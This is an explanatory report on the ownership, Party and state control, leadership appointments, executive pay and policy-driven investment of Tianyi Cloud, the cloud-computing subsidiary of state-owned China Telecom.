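# Tianyi Cloud: state ownership, Party control and its role as a national compute provider

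## Who owns Tianyi Cloud

Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) is the cloud-computing business of China Telecom, one of the country's three big state-owned telecoms operators. It rents out computing power, storage and software over a network, so that a hospital or a ministry can run its systems without buying servers. Customers can share machines with others (public cloud), have machines reserved for them (private or dedicated cloud), or use small sites close to their own premises (edge cloud). Part of the business belongs to a separate legal entity, Tianyi Cloud Technology Co., Ltd. ("the cloud company"), which dates from 1 July 2021, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation that gave it an award.

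China Telecom had run a cloud-computing branch since 2012, as BTW Media reported in *The province is the product*, and in 2021 turned it into Tianyi Cloud, a subsidiary with registered capital of RMB 4 billion. The branch had been part of China Telecom and had no shareholders of its own. Becoming a subsidiary gave the business equity that others could buy, and other investors bought stakes in 2022.

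### From the State Council to the cloud company

The State Council, China's cabinet, is at the top of the chain and exercises ownership of the largest state companies on behalf of the state. It delegates the shareholder's role in companies outside finance to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). A company that SASAC supervises is called a central state-owned enterprise. Provinces and cities own companies too, and several of those also hold shares in China Telecom.

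SASAC grades the companies it supervises every year. According to the parent company's recruitment notice, China Telecom's *中国电信集团有限公司2022年度春季校园招聘公告* (2022), SASAC had given it an A for annual operating performance nine years running. SASAC has also intervened, in a small way, in pay at the listed subsidiary, one level below the company it supervises directly. In February 2021 the subsidiary's board approved a bonus scheme tied to the share price for 8,239 core staff, and the company renamed the scheme on SASAC's instruction, according to a note in China Telecom's annual report for 2025, *2025 年年度报告* (2026).

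China Telecommunications Corporation, or China Telecom Group, is an unlisted parent company wholly owned by the state. Its paid-in capital rose by RMB 360 million during 2025, to RMB 214.4 billion. The annual report's shareholder section identifies SASAC as the "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities rules for whoever ultimately directs a company, while the financial statements list China Telecom Group as the ultimate parent. The two are compatible because the Group is the last company in the ownership chain and SASAC is a government body.

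The listed company below the Group is China Telecom Corporation Limited, whose shares trade in Shanghai and Hong Kong. At the end of 2025 the Group held 58,476,519,174 of the company's 91,507,138,699 shares, or 63.90%, and the same proportion of the votes.

Wikipedia still gives the Group's stake as 70.89%, a figure from 2016. Before the Shanghai flotation of August 2021, the Group held 57.38 billion shares, which would be 70.89% of about 80.9 billion. The company has since issued new shares to others, raising the total to 91.5 billion and reducing the Group's percentage without the Group selling any shares. A lock-up, or temporary ban on selling, covered the Group's 57.38 billion shares until 20 February 2025. These shares make up 62.7% of today's total, slightly less than the Group's full stake, because it owns another 1.10 billion shares that the lock-up did not cover. The Group can now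 sell, though it has promised not to do so below the flotation price for two years. Its holding did not change during 2025.

The listed company in turn directly holds 89% of the cloud company. Outside shareholders are unusual among its main subsidiaries. It wholly owns 15 of the 18 named in the annual report, and the exceptions are the cloud company, an artificial-intelligence subsidiary (also 89%) and the in-house finance company (70%).

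| Owner | Company owned | Stake at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The state, with SASAC as its shareholder | China Telecom Group | Wholly state-owned |
| China Telecom Group | The listed company | 63.90% |
| The listed company | The cloud company | 89% |
| Outside investors | The cloud company | 11% |

### The investors of 2022

The 11% traces back to a government campaign to integrate central state-owned enterprises, which SASAC discussed at a meeting on 12 July 2022. Zhong (2022), in *Central SOEs to step up effective integration*, reported that the aim was to stop these companies from competing with near-identical products and building the same facilities twice. According to Tianyi Cloud's own *共铸国云 智领未来丨天翼展翅,铸强国之云* (2023), the meeting also heard that China Telecom had brought in several central state-owned enterprises as strategic investors to build a "national cloud", the official label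 for a platform led by China Telecom.

Architects' Tech Alliance's *What Is the “National Cloud”* names four investors, all central state-owned enterprises: the electronics groups China Electronics and China Electronics Technology Group, and China Chengtong and China Guoxin, which invest state capital. The evidence for these names is weaker than the evidence for the investment round itself. The article is an industry commentary, and it describes the four as joining China Telecom in *establishing* the cloud company, which was already a year old by then. Trivium China's *A cloud over the state* (2022) partly supports one of the names, China Electronics. In its account of the national cloud's launch later that July, China Telecom led the project with SASAC behind it, and China Electronics had a supporting role, which does not establish that it held shares in the company.

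It is less clear how much money changed hands. The cloud company's registered capital was RMB 4.764 billion at the end of 2025, up from RMB 4 billion at its founding. If stakes follow registered capital, as they normally do in a Chinese limited company, the outside investors' 11% corresponds to about RMB 524 million and the listed company's 89% to RMB 4.24 billion. The listed company's share would then exceed the entire founding capital, so it must also have added to its holding at some point.

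None of this shows what investors paid in the 2022 round. Investors in a growing business usually pay well above the nominal amount, and the excess goes into reserves. The subsidiaries note in China Telecom's annual report gives the 89% stake and the registered capital, but not the other holders' names, what they paid or how much of the remaining 11% each holds. It also doesn't show whether any of the 2022 investors has since sold.

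### Economic share and voting control

Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives the Group's economic share of the cloud company. This is the part of its profit that would reach the Group if each company paid out everything it earned:

63.90% × 89% = 56.87%

If Tianyi Cloud distributed RMB 100 million in profit, the outside investors would receive RMB 11 million and the listed company RMB 89 million. The Group's 63.90% stake in the listed company corresponds to about RMB 56.9 million of that, and the listed company's other shareholders would have a claim on the remaining RMB 32.1 million. Because the listed company's 89% stake is a rounded figure, the Group's true share could be between about 56.6% and 57.2%.

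The Group has 57% of the economic interest in the cloud company but controls 89% of the votes, assuming that votes follow capital, which is the default in Chinese company law. Because it owns a majority of the listed company, it can decide who is elected to that company's board. The listed company's management then casts the votes attached to its 89% stake in the cloud company as a single block, with no reduction for the 36.10% of the listed company that others own.

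Changing a limited company's articles, raising its capital or merging it takes two thirds of the votes. The Group's 89% lets it do any of these without other shareholders' support, which it would need with 57%. The holders of the other 11% could still have a veto over particular decisions if they negotiated one in a shareholders' agreement, as minority investors often do.

### What private and foreign shareholders hold

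The shares that trade in Hong Kong make up 15.17% of the listed company. Nearly all of them are registered in the name of HKSCC Nominees, a custodian that holds shares for brokers' clients. Mainland investors can buy in Hong Kong and foreigners can buy in Shanghai, so the 15.17% is not a reliable measure of foreign ownership.

An upper limit is easier to establish. Besides the Group, the ten largest shareholders include five that China Telecom classes as state-owned:

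- Guangdong Rising, 5.24%
- Zhejiang's provincial finance company, 2.34%
- Jiangsu Guoxin, 1.05%
- Fujian's investment group, 1.01%
- an arm of the power company State Grid, 0.48%

Together with the Group, they own about 74% of the listed company. Private and foreign investors can therefore own at most 26%, and probably own less, since other state-controlled funds may be among the smaller holders. A 26% stake in the listed company amounts to an indirect stake of about 23% in the cloud company. If the cloud company's other direct shareholders are all state enterprises, at least 77% of its profit belongs to parts of the Chinese state.

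These shareholders mainly receive income. The board proposed dividends of RMB 0.2720 a share for 2025, a total of RMB 24.9 billion. Roughly RMB 15.9 billion of that would go to the Group and RMB 9 billion to everyone else.

The other shareholders also get a vote, on a limited range of matters. China Telecom's *2022 年第二次临时股东大会会议资料* (2022) lists four items for a meeting on 6 January 2023: directors' pay, an agreement with the mast operator China Tower and a ceiling on the year's dealings with it, a new director, and a new independent director. On ordinary business like this, the Group wins any vote in which it takes part. More important matters, such as amending the articles, need two thirds of the votes at the meeting. The Group's 63.90% is less than two thirds of all shares, but it is enough unless holders of more than about 95.8% of the shares attend. Even then, the other shareholders, including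 provincial state companies, would have to vote almost unanimously to defeat the Group.

Minority shareholders have the most influence over the listed company's deals with the Group, because stock-exchange rules bar an interested shareholder from voting on its own large transactions. In 2025 the listed company bought RMB 18.3 billion of construction and design work and RMB 23.4 billion of maintenance and similar services from the Group and its other subsidiaries. Outside shareholders can reject such contracts when they come to a vote, but they cannot choose the cloud company's managers, set its budget or decide who may invest in it, because they own shares in its parent and have no vote at the cloud company's meetings.

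### Tianyi Cloud revenue is not the cloud company's revenue

The figure most often cited under the Tianyi Cloud name is revenue, which the listed company's English filings report as revenue from "China Telecom Cloud". It came to RMB 120.7 billion in 2025, 23% of the listed company's revenue of RMB 523.9 billion. Growth has slowed sharply. Revenue more than doubled in each of two years, reaching RMB 57.9 billion in 2022 (杨, *中国电信将增加产业数字化投资*, *China Securities Journal*, 2023). In the first half of 2026 it rose 7.8% to RMB 61.8 billion (China Telecom, *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*, 2026).

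This figure covers the whole listed company and overlaps with other revenue lines in its accounts. In the same half-year, the "Intelligence Business", which covers computing power, platforms, data, models and intelligent applications, brought in only RMB 31.1 billion, about half of the cloud figure. A further RMB 16.4 billion of revenue came from outside the company's principal businesses. Even if all of this revenue were from cloud, at least RMB 14 billion of the cloud figure would have to come from the Communications Business, which includes mobile and fixed-line services. The cloud total therefore depends heavily on how China Telecom separates cloud sales from network sales.

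Many of the sales go through other parts of China Telecom rather than the cloud company. Caixin's *China’s Telecom Giants Plan to Go Deeper Into the Cloud* (2023) reports that China Telecom's provincial subsidiaries have sales teams with orders to win cloud customers. The listed company's Shanghai branch is the seller in two contracts from that city. One, 中国(上海)自由贸易试验区管理委员会保税区管理局's *上海东方枢纽国际商务合作区综合信息管理服务平台市政务云资源服务合同*, is for a year of government cloud from 9 September 2026, including servers for computing power, at a new international business zone. The other, 上海市青浦区卫生健康事业发展中心's *2026年长三角一体化示范区青浦卫生健康行业云服务项目的合同*, provides a district health authority with cloud computing, storage for medical images, security and encryption. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Tianyi Cloud* presents the service as a product of China Telecom's Ningbo branch.

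Customers who buy online deal more directly with the cloud company, which runs the website ctyun.cn. BTW Media noted that, under the site's terms, the actual provider may be one of the company's subsidiaries.

When a branch signs the contract and the cloud company supplies some of the service, the two must divide the money. Outsiders cannot see the internal price they use, because consolidated accounts cancel out sales between a parent and its subsidiaries. That price largely determines how profitable the cloud company looks, and it matters a good deal to the investors who hold 11%, because their majority partner is on both sides of the transaction.

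The cloud company's profit is hard to estimate from the published accounts. China Telecom reports its entire operation as one business segment, so it gives no segment profit for cloud, and its subsidiaries note has no revenue or profit figure for the cloud company. It classes none of its minority interests as material, so it gives no summary accounts for the subsidiaries that have them. The outside shareholders' share of the cloud company's result is included in the profit attributable to minority shareholders across all subsidiaries, which was RMB 38 million in 2025 after a loss of RMB 37 million in 2024. But that total also includes the finance company, the artificial-intelligence subsidiary and a quantum-technology firm that China Telecom acquired during 2025, so the cloud company could have made either a healthy profit or a loss.

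## Who appoints its leaders and takes its major decisions

China Telecom Group has enough votes to fill most of the seats on the listed company's board. At the largest central state-owned enterprises, such as the Group, the Communist Party chooses the top leaders, and the company's own bodies then appoint them under company law. In most companies, the shareholders elect a board, which hires the managers.

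### Who chooses the Group's leaders

The Party's central leadership chooses the chairmen and general managers of several dozen of these enterprises, including China Telecom Group. The Central Organization Department, the Party's personnel office, vets the candidates and announces the decision. SASAC's Party committee normally picks the deputy general managers. SASAC also appoints the outside directors, who sit on the Group's board but have no management role there.

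A leadership change at China Electronics, one of Tianyi Cloud's reported investors, shows how such appointments are usually made. On 24 July 2026 an official of the Central Organization Department told a meeting of the company's leaders that the Party centre had made Li Jun a director, general manager and deputy secretary of the Party group, the Party organisation at the top of the enterprise, according to 泉州网's *中央决定，三人职务调整* (2026). The announcement added that the appointments would follow the law and the company's charter. The Party centre had therefore decided both the corporate posts and the Party post before the legal procedure was complete.

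SASAC's own appointment notices are similarly brief. In October 2026 it named Chen Guoping an outside director of China Telecom Group. 新华网's *央企人事丨6户中央企业外部董事职务变动* (2026) and 第一财经's *国务院国资委：6户中央企业外部董事职务变动* (2026) both carried the notice, which covers six enterprises and gives no reason for the choice or length of term. It also names two outside directors for China Electronics Technology Group, reportedly another investor in the cloud company. If so, SASAC chooses directors for both the cloud company's controlling owner and one of its minority shareholders.

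Ke Ruiwen has chaired the Group since April 2019. He is also secretary of its Party group, according to 财联社's July report *许昆林王新伟会见中国电信董事长柯瑞文* (2026). When the Group revised its leaders' duties in June 2026, Ke kept overall charge and direct oversight of the audit department, according to 运营商财经网's *中国电信集团管理层分工重新确定* (2026). Liu Guiqing is general manager, and the deputy general managers include Liu Ying, Huang Zhiyong and Li Yunzhuang. Tang Ke, a former deputy general manager, has been a director of the Group since January 2026.

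All six also have senior jobs at the listed company. Ke is its chairman and chief executive, Liu Guiqing is its president, and the other four are executive vice presidents.

### Group posts came first

China Telecom's annual report for 2025 gives the dates of each executive's appointments at both levels, so readers can check their order.

| Executive | Group post | Listed-company post | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
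| Tang Ke | Deputy general manager, 23 June 2021 | Executive vice president, 29 November 2021 | 159 days |
| Li Yinghui | Chief accountant, 22 February 2022 | Chief financial officer, 26 April 2022 | 63 days |
| Liang Baojun | General manager, 21 May 2024 | President, 12 July 2024 | 52 days |
| Liu Ying | Deputy general manager, 9 June 2024 | Executive vice president, 25 March 2025 | 289 days |
| Huang Zhiyong | Deputy general manager, 25 February 2025 | Executive vice president, 16 May 2025 | 80 days |
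| Liu Guiqing | General manager, 27 March 2025 | President, 16 May 2025 | 50 days |

Executives can also leave the Group before the listed company. Liang left his Group posts on 16 January 2025 and the listed company on 10 February, after which the listed company had no president for 95 days. Its board met on 25 March and appointed Liu Ying an executive vice president, but left the presidency empty. Two days later Liu Guiqing became the Group's general manager, and in May the listed company's board appointed him president. The nomination committee reviewed his candidacy on the same day the board approved it.

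The formal steps depend on the job. For a president, the nomination committee reviews the candidate and the board votes. For an executive vice president, the listed company's president nominates the candidate, as China Telecom recorded when Li Yunzhuang, already a deputy general manager of the Group, got the job in August 2026. A director also needs a shareholders' vote, so Liang became president in July 2024 but joined the board only on 21 August. The Group had nominated him, according to China Telecom's notice that July.

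The Group post evidently brings the matching listed-company post with it. In all six cases, the person appointed had just received the corresponding job at the Group, which would be very unlikely if the listed company had run a separate search each time. The annual report also supports this, giving "job transfer" as the reason for Liu Guiqing's, Liu Ying's and Huang's appointments.

But the dates cannot show who made the choice. The Party may have decided both appointments at once, leaving the listed company to complete the formalities. The directors may have given their views beforehand, or may have wanted one team to run both companies. Each of these would produce the same sequence of dates, and company filings do not record the private discussions that could show which happened.

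The executives' careers also suggest that, in practice, they work for the state sector as a whole. Liang was a deputy general manager of China Unicom, a state-owned competitor, before he took over at China Telecom. Liu Guiqing previously ran China Unicom's operations in Hunan and then Jiangsu. Li Yinghui came from the power company Huaneng.

In November 2026 the Group named Yang Zhijun as chief accountant and a member of its Party group, according to 人民邮电报's *杨志军任中国电信集团有限公司总会计师、党组成员* (2026). Li Yinghui, the previous chief accountant, stepped down as the listed company's board secretary on 22 October but remained its chief financial officer, China Telecom announced that day. If the earlier pattern holds, Yang will take over as chief financial officer within a few months.

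### The cloud company's managers and board

The listed company chooses the cloud company's board, and under the usual rules that board appoints the general manager. Because the cloud company is unlisted, it does not have to notify a stock exchange when its chairman or general manager changes, so its appointments lack the dated notices that make the listed company's easy to follow.

For managers below the top level, helping to run the cloud business appears to be one posting in a China Telecom career. Li Yunzhuang was a deputy head of China Telecom's cloud-computing branch and then a deputy general manager of the cloud company. He then ran the Hainan and Zhejiang branches before being promoted to the Group. Guan Lixin, another former deputy general manager of the cloud company, was also its general counsel and union chair. She is now a senior official of the Group's union and an employee director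 on the boards of both the Group and the listed company.

The provincial branches, which sign many of the cloud contracts, exchange leaders in the same way. C114通信网's *中国电信再调整两省总经理* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the head of the Xinjiang branch took over Li's old post in Zhejiang, and the head of the Tianjin branch replaced him in Xinjiang. Both men had been Party secretary and general manager of their old branches, and both kept the two titles at their new ones.

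The listed company also sets governance rules for its subsidiaries. According to its annual report, it has written model articles of association for four types of governance structure and wants outside directors to form a majority on subsidiary boards. An outside director does not work in the subsidiary's management but may well be an employee of the parent, so an outside majority does not guarantee independence from the parent. It does prevent the cloud company's managers from controlling the board that supervises them. If most of the outside directors come from China Telecom, it also increases the parent's control.

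The same policy puts subsidiary managers on fixed-term contracts with agreed targets, and their pay and renewal depend on the results. China Telecom presents this as a market-style reform that gives subsidiaries more authority over their own business. It is also a state programme, and the government grades companies on it. China Telecom's *2025 Sustainability (ESG) Report* cites an A grade for key reforms in four consecutive years of assessments of central state-owned enterprises, and second place among them in 2024.

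The annual report describes these rules for subsidiaries in general. It does not list the cloud company's directors or indicate whether the 2022 investors have seats on its board.

### How a major decision passes through the company

China's Company Law gives the Party organisation in a state-funded company the task of studying and discussing major operating and management matters. Party regulations issued at the end of 2019 require the Party organisation in a state enterprise to discuss such matters before the board or the managers decide them.

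If managers want to build a large, expensive data centre, they draw up a proposal and take it to the Party organisation, which can support it, ask for changes or object. If the proposal proceeds, it goes to the board, or to senior management if the board has delegated decisions of that size. Board committees first examine anything within their remit, such as accounts or appointments. Shareholders vote only on the few matters that the law, the listing rules or the articles reserve for them. The managers then carry out the decision.

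Formally, the board decides on proposals after the Party organisation has discussed them. This separation is weaker in practice because the same people take part in both stages. Ke leads the Group's Party group, chairs the Group's board, and is chairman and chief executive of the listed company. When either board considers a proposal that the Party group has discussed, Ke has already led that earlier discussion. Party discipline also obliges members to carry out their organisation's decisions, so a director who belongs to the Party group is not free to consider the proposal afresh.

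The listed company publishes records of its decisions only from the committee stage onward. On 22 October 2026 the audit committee approved the third-quarter report and the nomination committee approved a new board secretary, before the full board passed both items by ten votes to none, according to China Telecom. Three directors were absent and voted by proxy. Ke and Lyu Yongzhong gave their proxies to Liu Guiqing, the Group's general manager, who cast three of the ten votes. Lyu, the chairman of Guangdong Rising, one of the provincial state shareholders, was the only director nominated by a shareholder other than the Group.

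Both items were routine, and unanimous votes are common on company boards everywhere. The record does not show whether the Party organisation had discussed anything beforehand, or whether it has ever stopped a plan that the board would have approved. Establishing this would require the proposals from before and after the Party's discussion, and company filings contain neither.

### How the state sets executives' pay

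The listed company paid its chairman, Ke, RMB 751,100 before tax for 2025, and Liu Guiqing RMB 732,600. Both sums are modest for a company with a net profit of RMB 33.2 billion. Johnny Ng, an independent director and former KPMG partner, earned about two thirds as much as Ke for a part-time role.

The headline figure excludes a bonus of RMB 367,500 for 2024 and an incentive payment of RMB 837,200 for 2022 to 2024, both of which Ke received in 2025. Including these, he received about RMB 1.96 million that year.

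The annual report lists SASAC's requirements first among the bases for executive pay, ahead of the company's own pay plan, each person's responsibilities and market conditions. Formally, a remuneration committee advises, the board sets managers' pay and shareholders set directors' pay. The committee met once in 2025 and discussed only the fee for a prospective independent director. This is consistent with SASAC making the important decisions on executive pay, although the board could have dealt with the subject without a committee meeting.

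The executives also have little personal financial interest in the share price, because none of them held shares at the end of 2025 and the bonus scheme linked to the share price excludes them. Their appraisals cover financial results, customers, compliance, the year's priority tasks and how well they develop "cadres", the Party's term for officials and managers. SASAC adds to these pressures from above by setting yearly targets for the Group.

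China Telecom's board put its new 2026 plan for directors' pay directly to shareholders at the annual meeting in May because every director had an interest in it, according to the company's meeting papers. Under the plan, the company holds back part of the executive directors' performance pay until after the annual report. If the company goes from profit to loss and their average performance pay does not fall accordingly, the company must explain why.

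### Is the listed company independent of its parent?

The annual report states that the Group exercises its rights through the shareholders' meeting and has never gone beyond them to interfere, directly or indirectly, in the listed company's decisions. It also describes the company as independent in "business, assets, finance and other respects". The standard heading above this answer covers assets, personnel, finance, organisation and business, but the answer does not name personnel, where the overlap is greatest, or organisation.

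The claim can be literally true and still be of little use to investors, because a parent has no need to give its subsidiary improper instructions when the same people, including Liu Guiqing, run both. When the current board took office in May 2026, five of its ten members had posts at the Group: the four executive directors, all of whom the Group had nominated, and Guan, the employee director.

China Telecom can point to real limits on the Group's control. Board resolutions in Chinese companies generally need the votes of more than half of all directors, so the five directors who hold Group posts cannot pass one alone. Four of the others are independent, and in 2025 independent directors filled every seat on the audit, remuneration and nomination committees. The independent directors met separately three times that year to review dealings with the Group's finance company and with China Tower.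 Outside shareholders can also vote down the Group's large contracts with the listed company.

Overlapping posts are also normal in corporate groups. Private parent companies routinely send their executives to run subsidiaries, and many large companies elsewhere combine the roles of chairman and chief executive. China Telecom makes the second point in its 2026 interim results, where it has to explain why it combines the two roles despite Hong Kong's governance code. It argues that having one person in both roles speeds up decisions, under the supervision of the board and the independent directors.

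These safeguards limit a parent's ability to overcharge its subsidiary much more than its ability to choose the subsidiary's leaders. Independent directors review the candidates, but the annual report records no objection from any director in 2025, including to that year's appointments. Ng reported that he had voted for every proposal and had never hired an outside adviser to check one. He may have agreed with all of them or raised doubts before the meetings, but there is no public case of the independent directors rejecting a candidate from the Group.

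Directors who are independent of China Telecom can still have ties to the state. Two independent directors joined in May 2026. Liang Xuming spent much of his career at State Grid, whose subsidiary owns a small stake in the listed company. Chen Ji Min is a Macau businesswoman and a member of China's national political advisory body. The two directors they replaced came from government research institutes and took no fee.

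Outside shareholders have one little-used way to get a director onto the board, which is cumulative voting. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and its owner can put them all on one candidate. With four independent seats to fill, a group with more than a fifth of the votes cast can be sure of winning one. Shareholders other than the Group own 36.10%, enough for one seat if they agree on a candidate. For the five other directors elected in May, more than a third of the votes was enough to secure two seats, so the same shareholders could have won two. But they would have needed their own candidates, and the meeting papers listed only as many candidates as there were seats in each category.

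## How state policy shapes what it builds and buys

The state chooses China Telecom's leaders, then uses binding rules, assigned tasks and performance targets to shape what they build and buy. A binding rule is a law or regulation with penalties. An assigned task is work that SASAC or another central body gives to state enterprises, often at a meeting and without a statute behind it. A performance target is a measure that SASAC uses to grade a company's leaders. Most binding rules also apply to Alibaba and Tencent, but SASAC gives tasks and targets only to the companies it supervises.

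| Policy | Main channel | What it asks for | Does it reach private cloud companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and data security law | Binding rule | Important data kept in China, reviews of risky purchases | Yes |
| "East Data, West Computing" | Binding, through permits | Large data centres in eight hub regions | Yes |
| State Council's "AI+" opinions | General direction, which SASAC turns into tasks | Wide use of AI across the economy | As encouragement |
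| SASAC's "AI+" programme | Assigned task | AI applications, computing, data and models | No |
| New infrastructure and the 2026–2030 plan | Assigned task | Networks and computing built "moderately ahead" of demand | As encouragement |
| Domestic substitution | Binding on government buyers, a task for state enterprises | Chinese chips and software | When they sell to the state |
| SASAC's yearly assessment | Performance target | Profit, productivity, cash and returns | No |

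### Rules that bind every cloud company

The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major telecoms networks, to store in China the personal information and important data they collect there. The government must review their purchases of network equipment that might affect national security. China Telecom's annual report lists several rules from 2025, including labels on AI-generated content and compulsory audits of how companies handle personal data.

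State enterprises also answer to their shareholder for obeying the law. Under its compliance rules for central enterprises, *中央企业合规管理办法*, SASAC grades each company's compliance system and pursues those responsible for violations. A serious data leak at Tianyi Cloud could therefore expose its managers to action by both the internet regulator and SASAC.

"East Data, West Computing" is a 2022 plan to concentrate large data centres in eight hub regions. Four of them (Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou) have cheap land and plentiful power but few local customers, so they suit uses that can tolerate a delay, such as storage. The plan relies on officials' control over land and energy approvals rather than on ordering companies to build in particular places.

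China Telecom reports that it arranges its data centres around the strategy and reserves buildings, power and energy allowances in the hubs "moderately ahead" of need. Under a follow-up policy from December 2023, new data centres in the hubs should get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. China Telecom reported a figure of "over 80%" in its 2026 interim results.

### Tasks for state enterprises

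The State Council's "AI+" opinions, issued in August 2025, call for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Opinions of this kind guide officials and carry no penalties for companies. According to 环球网, SASAC runs its own "AI+" programme for central state-owned enterprises, covering applications, computing power, data and models, and promises to pursue it "all out". China Telecom's part includes leading a shared pool of computing power for state enterprises.

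China Telecom quickly adopts the language of these programmes. SASAC gathered the heads of central state-owned enterprises on 22 and 23 December 2025, according to 环球网's *国资委明确2026年央企五大重点任务* (2025). China Telecom's annual conference opened the next day and called for the "AI+" action and a nationwide computing network, with construction "appropriately forward-looking", as GMT8 Press reported in *China Telecom holds 2026 annual work conference* (2025). Because a company can repeat an official phrase without spending anything on it, the conference is better evidence of how instructions reach China Telecom than of how much it spends on them.

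SASAC also sets specific tasks for central state-owned enterprises. At a meeting on 20 August 2026, it introduced a joint project to develop uses for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Executives from 31 of these enterprises attended, according to Yicai Global's *China's SASAC Holds Meeting to Speed 6G Future Industry Development* (2026). China Telecom also opened a testing platform for cloud and network systems to outsiders because SASAC requires central enterprises to share such facilities. The platform has since supported projects with contracts worth more than RMB 6 billion, according to the World Broadband Association's *China Telecom's Cloud-Network Integration Pilot Platform Accelerates Government and Enterprise Digital Transformation* (2025).

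The broadest task is to build "new infrastructure", the government's term for the digital networks, data centres and computing facilities it treats as priorities for public investment. Liu Guiqing, the Group's general manager, said in September 2026 that at the start of the year the central leadership had ordered more work on "Six Networks", including computing and communications (东方财富网, *中国电信总经理刘桂清*, 2026). According to KPMG's summary (2026), the Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan give the state sector a role in "technological innovation, industrial control and security support".

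Later, more detailed plans put cumulative investment in information infrastructure at RMB 3.8 trillion by 2030 and call for the "orderly" deployment of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more AI chips, according to 新华网's *新基建工程需求旺盛 超大规模智算集群等成投资重点* (2026). The total is national, and no published document gives China Telecom a share of it, so outsiders can't check whether the company has a quota or is meeting it.

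### What the national cloud label requires

The national cloud label dates from SASAC's July 2022 meeting, where central enterprises signed 13 agreements to combine overlapping businesses. China Telecom's project was to coordinate technology, facilities and security, according to Open Source Linux's *How China Telecom Is Building the Nation's First "National Cloud"*, a brief republished summary. The company's targets for 2025 included 1.2 million servers.

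No published account of the meeting attaches a legal duty to these aims. The label does not appear to come with a licence, an exclusive right to state customers or an obligation to serve anyone. Tianyi Cloud's security duties come from laws that also apply to its competitors. China Telecom declared the national cloud "fully built" in its annual report for 2025, but it cited no standard for this and no certification by an outside body.

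The label hasn't ended duplication among state companies, although that was the purpose of the 2022 campaign. China Mobile and China Unicom, the other two big state carriers, are still expanding their own computing businesses. The label does give Tianyi Cloud a sales argument, particularly with state customers who want a politically safe supplier. According to the research firm IDC, Tianyi Cloud ranked fourth in China's public-cloud market in the second half of 2021 and was among the top three by the third quarter of 2025. The label may have contributed to that rise, but so may China Telecom's large provincial sales force.

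### How SASAC's targets reach managers

The leaders of each central enterprise sign a letter of responsibility for meeting SASAC's targets. Under rules from 2016, SASAC gives them one of four grades. Their bonus for a full term depends on the results and cannot exceed 30% of their total annual pay over that term, according to 浙江在线's *央企负责人将面临分类考核* (2016). China Telecom received its run of A grades under this system, and Ke Ruiwen's incentive payment for 2022 to 2024 was probably awarded under it too.

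SASAC revised the rules in 2019 and made net profit a main measure. To reach the top tier that year, a company needed a target of at least 7% growth in net profit and economic value added (profit after the cost of capital), or a level matching its best ever (陈 and 全, *国资委五方面发力助推中央企业高质量发展*, 2019). By December 2025 SASAC was also reporting productivity, the share of revenue collected in cash, profit margins and return on equity, according to 环球网's *国资委明确2026年央企改革路线图* (2025). SASAC publishes these figures for central enterprises as a group, and China Telecom's own targets are not public.

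Building data centres before customers need them tends to worsen nearly all of these measures at first. Under the 2016 rules, SASAC would keep a list of special items, including national security work, public services and strategic new industries, and make allowances if one of them seriously affected a company's results. Managers who lost money on an early AI data centre could still earn a good grade. Such an allowance would make it much easier for state enterprises to take on unprofitable projects, but there is no public record of China Telecom receiving one.

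The system may soon have a new legal basis, as an April 2026 draft revision of the law on state-owned enterprise assets includes a chapter on choosing and assessing managers. The draft gives the state economy a "leading and strategic support role" and also calls for the separation of government from enterprise. These aims conflict when a ministry wants something built.

### Domestic substitution, from policy to purchase

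Domestic substitution, or *xinchuang*, is the policy of replacing foreign chips and software in state systems with Chinese ones. The key instruction to state enterprises is secret, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a SASAC order of September 2022, known as Document 79, told them to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and report their progress every quarter.

Since the end of 2023, published rules have required Party and government offices buying computers and servers to ask for processors and operating systems that have passed a national security and reliability assessment. CTyunOS, Tianyi Cloud's server operating system, passed in 2025, and China Telecom's database product TeleDB passed in the first half of 2026. China Telecom is itself subject to the policy, but these approvals also make it easier for the company to sell to government. The annual report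 describes substitution at state enterprises as a market worth trillions of yuan.

In June 2026 China Telecom named the winners of an order for 40,000 high-performance servers to cover its needs for 2026 and 2027. The budget ceiling was RMB 11.55 billion (US$1.7 billion), according to Liu's *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (2026). The company had split the order by type of processor. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) reports the leading bids.

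| Processor type | Servers | Share of order | Leading bidder | Its bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, the design behind Huawei's Kunpeng chips | 28,000 | 70% | Sichuan Huakun Zhenyu | RMB 8.149 billion |
| C86, Chinese chips that run software written for Intel and AMD | 12,000 | 30% | ZTE | RMB 3.287 billion |

Huawei did not bid, but all six winners of the Arm package have public links to its Kunpeng chips. The notices did not disclose which processors the winners had offered, so these links do not establish that Huawei's chips took 70% of the order. One of the six, China Great Wall, is also a major shareholder in Phytium, another Chinese designer of Arm chips. China Great Wall belongs to China Electronics, a reported investor in Tianyi Cloud.

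The division into packages is stronger evidence of policy than the list of winners, because China Telecom chose the processor types before it saw any bids. A supplier offering ordinary Intel or AMD servers had no package to compete for. China Telecom's state-owned competitors buy in much the same way. Liu reported that China Mobile invited bids in April for nearly 63,000 servers, more than 40,000 of them Arm, and that most of the 87,000 servers China Unicom sought in 2025 used designs from Huawei or the Beijing chipmaker Hygon.

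No public document connects the policy to this order. China Telecom has not published its reasons for the 70:30 split or said whether the servers will run CTyunOS.

### Investment and dividends

China Telecom spent RMB 80.4 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets such as networks and data centres (its capital expenditure), with a quarter going to computing. In March 2026 Ke announced that total capital expenditure would fall by 9.2% that year, while spending on computing would rise by 26% (Caixin Global, *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth*, 2026).

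| RMB billion | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 20.2 | about 25.5 |
| Networks | 40.7 | about 30 |
| Other services and supporting facilities | 19.5 | about 17.5 |
| Total | 80.4 | 73 |

China Telecom plans to cut network spending by about twice as much as it increases computing spending. It could therefore follow the policy of building computing power early and still spend less overall, which suggests that it is not under orders to build at any cost.

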